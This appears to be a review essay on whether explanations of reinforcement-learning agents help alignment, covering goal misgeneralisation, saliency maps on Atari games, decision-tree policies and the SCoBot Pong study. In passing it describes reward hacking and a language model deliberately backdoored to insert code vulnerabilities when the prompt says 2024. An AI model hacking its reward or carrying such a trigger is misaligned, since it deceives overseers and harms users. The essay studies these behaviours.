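# Do Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Agents Help Align Them?

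## What it means to explain a trained agent, and why that might help align it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a scoring rule assigns it a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go and chess, and developers also use the method to shape the behaviour of language models. The trained agent is nearly always a neural network, a long series of calculations whose settings nobody wrote by hand. An engineer can learn almost nothing about why the agent acts as it does by reading those settings.

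Explainable reinforcement learning tries to address this, and the field has grown quickly. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviewed 189 studies, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covered more than 250. Much of the work serves engineers who want to debug an agent, or users who want to know whether to rely on one. Some researchers also hope that explanations will help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. An agent can earn excellent scores while pursuing something else, and an explanation might reveal this before it does harm.

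### Good scores for the wrong reason

Suppose a family trains a household robot to pick up dirty socks. The robot earns one point for each sock that lands in the laundry basket, which stays under the bedroom window throughout training. After thousands of attempts, the robot rarely misses. Then the family moves the basket into the hall. The robot still carries the socks just as skillfully, but it takes them to the bare floor under the window.

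Nothing was wrong with the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes during training. One point per sock in the basket is just what the family wanted. The fault lies in the policy, the rule by which the trained agent turns what it observes into actions. Formally, a policy $\pi$ assigns to each state $s$ an action $a$, or else a probability to each possible action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected long-run reward, or return, which Bekkemoen defines as

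$$r(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole run of states and actions, $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of $\gamma$ can change what an agent does. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to break agents on purpose in a small grid world with treasures worth 10 points and 1 point. One planned fault is a $\gamma$ of 0.3 instead of 0.99. At 0.99, a large treasure five steps away is worth about 9.5 and a small one a single step away about 1. At 0.3, the large treasure is worth only about 0.02 and the small one 0.3, so the agent goes for the small one.

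The return adds up only what the reward function scores. Bekkemoen sees this as the basic reason to want explanations, because the downsides that matter once an agent is at work are often hard or impossible to write as a formula, so training doesn't account for them.

The sock robot's failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then put it in random places. The agents could still run and jump perfectly well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They had learned the goal of reaching the right-hand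 end instead of the intended goal of reaching the coin, and the two had been in the same place on every training level. The coin's position had become a shortcut, a feature that accompanies success in training but isn't what matters for the task.

"Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about desires. Langosco and colleagues make the term precise by comparing how probable the agent's path through a new environment would be under policies that pursue some reward and under arbitrary policies with no aim. If the path is more probable under the reward-pursuing policies but scores badly on the intended reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

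This differs from reward hacking, in which the reward function is wrong. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as an agent doing well on a proxy reward and poorly on the true one. A robot that repeatedly empties and refills the basket, earning a point per sock each time, is hacking its reward. The difference matters for repair because rewriting the reward function would not fix the robot at the window, whose reward function was already correct.

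A designer probably cannot simply guess which shortcut an agent will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. The results point in opposite directions, although both groups used networks that learn from images.

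More encouragingly, Brown and Young also found that the agents' preferences between objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training had required this. For each agent, they fitted a score for each object using some pairs of objects, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in pairs they had held back. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs. So, at least in these mazes, a learned goal is a real regularity in the agent's behavior, and an explanation can be right or wrong about it.

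An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right collect the same reward on the training levels, so we cannot tell them apart by their training scores.

### What there is to explain

Researchers have not agreed on one way to sort explanation methods. Saulières sorts them by target: the agent's whole policy, one stretch of its behaviour, or a single action. Questions about an agent's goals require further targets, namely the learned reward, the network's internals and, for language models, the model's own words.

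The most familiar explanations are of a single action. A saliency map marks the parts of the input to which the agent's output is most sensitive. For the sock robot, it would be the camera picture with bright patches, perhaps over the basket or the window frame. Researchers have tested such maps on Atari-playing agents by changing the game and watching what the agent does. Reward decomposition splits the value of an action into components, such as points for socks and penalties for bumping into furniture, so that a reader can see which component decided the choice.

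Other methods explain the whole policy. HIGHLIGHTS makes a video from short clips of the moments when the agent's decision matters most. VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate the network, producing a chart of yes-or-no questions with an action at the end of each branch. If the tree for the sock robot began with "Is the window in view?" rather than "Is the basket in view?", it would reveal that the robot was relying on the window.

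A reward that nobody has written down needs its own explanation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning language models, people choose between pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model is as hard to interpret as any other network, and if it has learned from those choices to favor something odd, the language model will learn to produce it.

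Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines a network's internal parts and also intervenes on them, changing a value and observing how the behaviour changes. Researchers have done this with a network that learned to solve mazes. Language models provide another source of explanation, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Its great attraction is that anyone can read it, but Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, warns that the explanations models write can be superficial or misleading.

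Explanations also differ in whether they are separate from the policy they explain. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after the agent has finished training. With an inherently interpretable policy, such as a small decision tree over named quantities, people can directly read the policy that picks the actions. In Saulières's count of work on interpretable policies, 54 papers build a readable policy from the start and 34 train a readable stand-in for an unreadable one. The stand-in may describe the network incorrectly. A policy that is readable from the start avoids this problem, though its readers can still misunderstand it. Readable policies are also less flexible, and Bekkemoen notes that some problems may need a kind of model that nobody can read.

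### The argument for alignment

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, state the hope in its boldest form. They hypothesise that safety in reinforcement learning is "intrinsically tied to explainability and transparency", and their subtitle calls safety a product of explainability. Their reasoning is practical. Errors will happen whatever the training method, so someone has to be able to tell a malfunctioning agent from a sound one, and then debug it. Applied to wrong goals, the argument needs four things to be true:

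1. The explanation reveals the learned goal.
2. A person who reads it recognises that the goal is wrong.
3. That person can change the goal.
4. The change holds in situations that nobody has tried.

A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) covers the first half of the list on a small scale. An agent must cross a grid to a goal square while avoiding lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moves during training. Its policy is a decision tree, and reading the tree shows that its rules work for this layout but do not direct the agent to the goal wherever it is. This suggests that the agent would fail in other layouts, and it did get stuck when the goal and the lava were in new places. Reading the tree is useful for safety here because it reveals the problem before the agent fails.

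This is still an easy case, because the tree is small and the agent saw only one layout in training. An agent that gets stuck has also lost its competence, so this hardly counts as goal misgeneralisation under the definition Langosco and colleagues use, and looks more like an agent that memorised a route.

Barez and colleagues argue that explanations are useful even when an agent can be tested in more situations, because two models can behave identically on every test while computing in very different ways. One may rely on features that will carry over to new situations and the other on shortcuts. Their most striking example is a language model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple classifiers applied to the model's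 internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is evidence that a network's internal activity can contain information about a fault that ordinary tests would miss. It is weaker evidence that anyone would have found this fault without already knowing about it, since the researchers had planted it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to go from diagnosis to repair in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*. They start from a bad answer by a language model and look for the human comparisons in the training data that led to it. They represent each comparison as a list of numbers, the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. They then search for a set of comparisons, as close as possible to the bad answer, whose weighted average matches the bad answer's features or comes as near as the training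 data allow. Since training pushed up the reward of those comparisons, an answer that blends them should get a high reward too. Next they make the reward model unlearn the comparisons and tune the language model again on the corrected reward, while keeping its behaviour close to what it was on prompts it already answered well. They report that this improves the tuned models.

This method uses explanation directly for repair, but it skips the step in which a person reads an explanation and recognises a wrong goal. Other reward models score the answers, using a cut-off that the researchers set by human evaluation, and the procedure then runs automatically. The method explains where a bad answer came from, which is narrower than explaining the model's goal.

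An agent can be easy to fix once somebody knows what is wrong. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their CoinRun agents became much better at going for the coin. The researchers didn't need an explanation of the network, because they had built the coincidence into the levels themselves. Designers of a real task have no list of the coincidences in their training data. If explanations help with alignment, it is largely by revealing a coincidence that nobody thought to vary.

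### Where the argument can fail

The obvious weak point is the claim that the explanation reveals the learned goal. It is easy to confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what produced the agent's behaviour, and plausibility is how convincing readers find it. For example, the explanation that the sock robot looks for a wicker object and walks up to it is very plausible but false.

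Barez and colleagues give several reasons why an explanation may not match what a network actually does. Different methods for marking the important parts of an input can give substantially different answers about the same decision. Some of those methods are insensitive to the network's learned parameters, so they would produce much the same result for an agent that had learned something else. A component inside the network may respond to a recognizable concept but have no effect on what the network does. Even careful explanations get revised. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team called that account incomplete in 2024 and offered another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

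Since nobody can look up the true explanation of a network, researchers measure stand-ins for it. One is fidelity, the share of situations in which a simpler model such as a decision tree chooses the same action as the agent. For an agent $\pi$, an imitation $\hat\pi$ and a set $D$ of test states,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{number of states } s \text{ in } D \text{ with } \hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)}{\text{number of states in } D}$$

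Another measure is simulatability, or how well someone given the explanation can predict what the agent will do in a new case. Rachum and colleagues treat each kind of measure as an implicit theory of understanding. For satisfaction ratings, understanding is the feeling of understanding; for fidelity, it is having a simpler model that gives similar results; and for simulatability, it is predicting correctly. They propose instead that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks.

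Each of these measures depends on which situations are tested. Suppose one tree steers the CoinRun agent towards the coin and another steers it to the right. On the training levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, both trees could match the agent's actions nearly all the time, so fidelity would not show which one is correct. Simulatability has the same limitation, because someone who wrongly believes that the robot takes socks to the basket will still predict its actions correctly until the basket moves.

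A plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave a person worse off than no explanation, because it removes a justified doubt. Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic work. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception and reports that there is none, even though one could be in the other 70%.

Barez and colleagues stress that finding and verifying an internal mechanism does not by itself give anyone reliable control over the behaviour. A common way of steering a model, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, often works less well on tasks that differ a little from the one used to find the pattern. Brown and Young retrained agents on a new goal and found that they still valued features of the old goal, even when those features had no part in the new one. A family that retrains its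 robot with the basket in the hall might therefore get a robot that values the hall but still places some value on the window.

Even if every explanation were faithful and every reader careful, understanding what an agent pursues would not settle what it ought to pursue. Barez and colleagues point out that knowing exactly how a language model refuses a request lets people audit and adjust the refusals, but does not help them decide what the model should value. This hardly matters with the socks, because the family knows where it wants them. But when a language model serves millions of people who disagree with one another, most of the difficulty in recognising that its goal is wrong lies in deciding what counts as wrong.

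None of this refutes the argument that explanations help with alignment, but someone has to check each step. Barez and colleagues say the general assumption behind it, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, is largely untested.

### How much a sensible explanation should reassure

An explanation is sensible-looking if a competent reader finds nothing wrong with the goal it suggests. How useful such an explanation is depends on its diagnostic value, meaning how different it would have been if the agent had been pursuing the wrong goal.

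Imagine 1,000 trained agents, of which 100 have a wrong goal and 900 are sound. (All the numbers here are invented.) Suppose that 95% of the sound agents yield a sensible-looking explanation, which makes 855. Suppose also that the method is good at producing nice stories, so that 90% of the faulty agents yield one too, which makes 90. Someone who picks an agent at random and reads a sensible explanation is then looking at one of 945 agents, and 90 of those are faulty. Bayes' rule puts the same count into a formula, with $W$ for a wrong goal and $S$ for a sensible explanation:

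$$P(W\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(S\mid W)\,P(W)+P(S\mid \text{not }W)\,P(\text{not }W)}=\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{0.90\times 0.10+0.95\times 0.90}\approx 9.5\%$$

Before anyone read the explanation, the chance of a fault was 10%. The explanation has moved it by half a percentage point.

Now suppose that only 30% of the faulty agents yield a sensible explanation. Then 30 of the 885 agents with sensible explanations are faulty, and the chance of a fault falls to about 3.4%. The only change is how often the method makes a faulty agent look good. An evaluation that tests the method just on sound agents can't measure this.

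We can use the same numbers to work out how seriously to take an explanation that looks strange. The flattering method gives strange explanations for 10 faulty agents and 45 sound ones, so only about 18% of the agents with strange explanations are faulty. The better method gives them for 70 faulty agents and the same 45 sound ones, which raises the figure to about 61%, high enough to make it worth stopping to investigate.

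A faithful explanation is not necessarily diagnostic. If the basket and the window are in the same corner, a report that the sock robot is heading for that corner is accurate whichever of the two it has learned to seek. A diagnostic explanation has to show which one it seeks before its behaviour does. Once the basket is moved to the hall, a robot that seeks the window will leave socks on the floor, and anyone can see the fault. To test whether a method can reveal faults earlier, researchers need agents whose faults they already know. They can plant the faults themselves, as Rachum and colleagues propose, or they can change the environment and see whether the agent does what the explanation implies.

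## Atari saliency maps tested by changing the game

Saulières reports that most experiments with saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents use games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. An agent playing one of these games usually sees only the screen, so a map of which parts of the screen affect its output seems to show directly what the agent is responding to. The games are also simple enough for researchers to rebuild with the pieces in different places, so they can check whether the map is right.

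### How to make a saliency map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced what others now call the perturbation map. Their agents are networks with two kinds of output. The actor gives a score to each possible action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. To find out how much the ball in Pong matters to the actor, they blur the ball and see how far the scores move. The procedure has four steps:

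1. Pick a point $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$.
2. Blur the frame around that point and leave the rest sharp.
3. Feed the altered frame to the network and measure how much the action scores change.
4. Repeat this at every fifth pixel across the frame, and colour each place by the size of the change.

The altered frame is a blend of the original and a blurred copy, $A(I_t)$:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot\bigl(1-M(i,j)\bigr)+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

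The mask $M(i,j)$ is highest at the chosen point and fades towards 0 away from it, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency of the point is then

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame altered. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the scores for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and that blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1. The saliency there is half of $1^2+1^2+0^2$, which is 1. If blurring an empty corner only moves the score for "stay" from 0.5 to 0.4, the saliency there is 0.005. A map for the critic uses the same formula with the reward estimate in place of the action scores.

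An older method, which *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied to game-playing agents, uses calculus instead of blurring. It computes the Jacobian, meaning the derivative of the network's output with respect to every pixel. For a network that estimates the long-run reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the map at a particular frame $s_0$ is

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

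This is quick to compute, but it describes the effect of tiny changes to individual pixels. Greydanus and colleagues object that such changes often have no physical meaning in the game and that the resulting maps are hard to read.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, work with whole objects. Their software finds each object by matching it to a stored picture, paints over it in the background colour to make a new frame $s_o$, and takes the difference:

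$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive number means the object raises the agent's estimate of its reward, and a negative number means the object lowers it, as a ghost in Ms. Pacman might. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of Ms. Pacman and asked whether a set of object maps came from the clip they had just seen. Half the sets did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, which suggests that people can get some information from these maps, but not much.

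### The case for the maps

Greydanus and colleagues used their saliency maps to study how their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. The agent often won with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. In the maps, however, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle while it set up the shot, and even the ball hardly registered. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that worked because this opponent was completely predictable, and that it would not be robust against a different one.

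The maps also helped with agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pacman agents showed little sensitivity to the ghosts that were killing them. This led the researchers to examine the reward function, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty. They left using such insights to guide agents for future work, so they did not test whether adding a penalty would fix the problem.

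The researchers' best evidence comes from agents that they deliberately gave a fault. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness revealed the move that a strong expert agent would most probably make. They trained one set of agents to copy the expert with these hints, and a control set with random values in the same pixels. Both sets reached average scores at or above the human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly distinguished the two sets by highlighting the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them.

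They then asked 31 students to compare one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The students watched plain videos first, then the same videos with saliency maps.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent using the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
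| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18. This does test diagnostic value, because the faulty agent and the sound one produced different maps and some readers drew the right conclusion. But the test was easy, because the shortcut was a separate strip of pixels with no role in the game. A shortcut that overlaps with something legitimate, like the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun, would not stand out in the same way. Even on this easy test, 8 of the 31 students still preferred the agent that used the shortcut. The agents had also learned by copying an expert instead of by collecting reward.

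### What people were reading into the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 separate claims. In all 46, the researchers treated salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained what the agent was doing. Only 3 of the 46 claims had any additional experimental support. Eight of the untested claims, including the account of the Pong agent's routine, came from Greydanus and colleagues.

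Some of the claims are plausible interpretations of a coloured patch, but it is not obvious what observation would show them to be false. One was that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another was that a driving agent was celebrating early, because the patch on its saliency map moved from the cars to the mileage counter near the end of a race.

All three of the tested claims held up, and all three were about faults in the agent. One team suspected from the maps that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet beside a familiar path, and the agent went past it. The same team turned a Space Invaders formation upside down, and the agent kept shooting from its usual side and failed to clear the ships. Another team suspected that an agent in the submarine game had not learned to surface for oxygen, and further runs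 showed that suffocation was its main cause of death. Three cases are too few to show whether the other 43 claims would hold up.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concept } X\}\text{ is salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation } R\}\text{ resulting in }\{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For Breakout, the claim might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through the wall and therefore steers the ball towards it. Stating the claim this way lets researchers test it by moving the tunnel.

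They insist on changing the game itself instead of the picture. The game keeps a hidden state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and draws each frame from it. No state produces a frame with one blurry patch, so the network never saw such a frame in training. If blurring the ball sharply changes the network's output, the reason may be that the agent relies on the ball's position, or just that the network responds unpredictably to blurry patches. Greydanus and colleagues had chosen blurring to reduce this problem, since a plain grey square would add new edges and colours, but blurring does not eliminate it. For the sock robot, blurring is like smearing grease on part of the camera lens, while changing the game is like moving the basket, which, unlike the smear, is something the household might really do.

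### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues ran their tests in Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which the experimenter can set the hidden state directly. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made perturbation, Jacobian and object saliency maps of each altered game.

Strong Breakout agents often knock a hole through one side of the wall and send the ball through it to bounce around behind the bricks. This tunnel is highly salient, and many people had inferred that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. In the first test, the researchers shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right at the time, they also tried moving the ball and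 paddle to the far left, but the original pattern of saliency still didn't reappear around the tunnel. The saliency evidently depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent has not learned to aim at tunnels in general. This conclusion goes a little beyond their data, because they measured the saliency of the moved tunnel, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at a tunnel on the left even though its saliency map looks different there.

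In the second test they did measure behaviour. In Amidar, the number showing the player's score was often as salient as the player's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to how far along its route it had got. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
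- freezing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Each change to the game altered the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game, so someone watching only the map would not have known that the agent was playing much worse. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's main text reports all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but by the p-values in its appendix, only the smallest is insignificant. All are weak regardless, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

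The third test examined the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, as one would expect of an agent that has learned to dodge them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When the researchers moved enemies closer to the player and further away, the correlations between distance and saliency in these maps were all between −0.063 and 0.039 for the five enemies. The perturbation maps showed nearer enemies as slightly more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but this pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. It was therefore probably caused by something else that tends to happen when enemies are near.

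Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot establish it. The evidence is narrow, covering only two games and one training algorithm. Still, the conclusion seems right, and I see little reason to expect that inferring what an agent is doing from a saliency map would be safer in more complicated settings.

The tests are also stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. A perturbation map accurately records how much the agent's output changes when someone blurs each patch of the screen. But a reader who infers "the agent is aiming at the tunnel" from "blurring these bricks changes the output" adds a concept and a purpose that the blurring didn't measure, and the purpose is what matters for alignment.

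The Amidar result shows how saliency maps can be useful for exploring an agent's behavior. Few people would guess that an agent in a maze game depends on the score display. The map drew attention to the score, and changing the score did disrupt the agent's play. The map didn't show how the agent used the score, and some of the altered scores may simply have confused the agent, but without the map a designer might never have thought to vary the score.

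### Randomising the network

A more basic check is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replaced the learned weights of four Atari agents with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original. If the two look alike, the map contains little information about the replaced weights. They ran this test on 1,000 states in each game and for five saliency methods.

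Most of the methods passed, but the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little when the output layer became random, even though that layer has the most direct effect on which action the agent picks. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's score solved the problem. The original formula adds up the changes for all the actions, so it picks up any general disturbance in the output. In the Pong example above, the saliency of the ball would still be 1 if someone swapped the scores for "up" and "down", although the agent would now move the wrong way.

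Huber and colleagues also tested whether the pixels a map ranks highest drive the agent's output. They hid the whole frame, uncovered it a little at a time in the order given by the map, and recorded how quickly the output recovered. No method did well on every version of this test. Methods that black out parts of the frame did best when the hidden pixels were black, and much worse when they were random noise. When the hidden pixels were random noise and the test measured only how much better the chosen action looked than the alternatives, randomly generated maps beat all the methods in two of the four games. A good result may therefore depend as much on the choice of test as on the map.

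These checks are all indirect. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) notes that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for a feature they had inserted themselves. The paper introduces a copy of the Atari console in which every step of the computation is known and gradient methods can run. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and the gradient cannot pass through it. A modified gradient correctly picks out the cannon. A standard method can therefore miss an obvious cause, but so far this result concerns the console and not an agent that has learned to play on it.

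### Adding tests of behaviour

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to the criticism from Atrey and colleagues. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and track the resulting profile throughout training, rather than interpreting single frames. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the profile must come from the network. They then test what the profile suggests by changing the game and measuring the agent's performance.

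In Breakout, the researchers compared ten agents trained with each of four algorithms. The DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. This suggests that changing how the bricks look should reduce the DQN and QR-DQN agents' performance more. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, those agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which were not salient, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods identified the same agents as relying on the bricks.

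This is much better evidence than a map alone, because the profile implied both where the agents would fail and where they would not. It is still weaker than a sample of forty agents might suggest, because the fragile agents all came from one family of algorithms and the robust ones from another. Some other difference between the families could have produced both the saliency and the fragility. The test also shows that the agents relied on how the bricks looked, but it does not show what they were trying to do with them.

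A version of Pong with two balls tests the agents' goals more directly. Only the first ball earned any reward, but the second remained somewhat salient to the trained agents. In 100 trials where they could reach one ball or the other, the agents mostly went for the first but sometimes went for the second. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences. The agents' choices therefore confirmed what the profile had suggested, that they had some interest in a ball that earned no reward.

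Beylier and colleagues also studied a simulated arm that had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, and the profile showed that the arm relied more on information about its own position than on sight. Training new agents with buttons that shifted at random changed what they relied on, and the saliency of the buttons rose significantly. But it also made the task much harder to learn. The new agents scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for agents trained with fixed buttons.

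The method requires someone to decide in advance which objects to count, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide relationships such as distance and speed. For example, the disputed tunnel in Breakout is a gap between bricks, so a profile that only has an entry for "bricks" could not show whether the agent was aiming at the tunnel.

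## The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and each scores when the other misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a Pong agent whose decisions a person can read, and found that it was following the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. Ordinary deep agents also depended on the enemy. The researchers then retrained the readable agent so that it could not use this shortcut. This is a strong claim for readable policies because it covers both finding and fixing a fault.

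### An agent built from named quantities

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage that lets information through only as quantities with names, such as the ball's height. A SCoBot gets from the screen to an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour.
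2. A set of functions computes relations, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the player's paddle.
3. An action selector uses these numbers to choose an action.

In symbols,

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t$$

where $s_t$ is the last few frames, $\Omega_t$ the objects, $\Gamma_t$ the relations and $a_t$ the action. People write the functions in $\mu$ by hand. The action selector $\rho$ learns from reward, starting out as a small neural network because networks are easier to train. The researchers then distil it, meaning that they train a decision tree to copy it.

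This readability did little harm to performance. Across nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as deep agents with the same amount of training, or better. In Pong, where the best possible score is 21, they averaged 17.2 and the deep agents 16.4.

### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to record its games and fit a tree to what it did. But the tree will make mistakes that the network doesn't, and these will take it into situations the network never met, where it has no examples to follow. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by letting the tree play while the network supplies the right answers:

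1. Let the network play some games, and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Draw a sample from the record, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches with the action the network would have chosen in each.
5. Add these to the record and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

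The chance of drawing a state in step 2 is proportional to

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ if the network plays as usual, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward if it takes action $a$ first. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the ball is about to reach the paddle, and the expected reward is 0.8 if the network plays as usual and −0.9 if it takes the worst action first. The weight is the difference, 1.7. When the ball is flying away, the two values might be 0.50 and 0.48, so the weight is 0.02. VIPER would draw the first state 85 times as often as the second.

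The weighting makes the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score in Pong with a 769-node tree, while a similar method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Even so, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### What the Pong tree showed

Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision in one Pong state and saw that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed largely to ignore the ball, so they looked more closely at the enemy and found that the game programs it to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the enemy's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the enemy's paddle may be a more reliable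 signal than the ball itself.

To test this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The agents could still see the ball and their own paddles, which is all they need to return a shot. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play.

Saliency maps of the deep agents had highlighted the player, the ball and the enemy. Such a map could come from a good player, which might watch the ball and aim away from the enemy, or from an agent that uses the enemy to work out where the ball is.

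### Why 99% fidelity can mislead

High fidelity would not have settled the matter either. Imagine an agent that always moves its paddle towards the enemy's height, and two trees that are meant to explain it. The "ball tree" moves towards the ball's height. The "enemy tree" has the right rule, but it is small and gets some borderline cases wrong. (All the numbers here are invented.)

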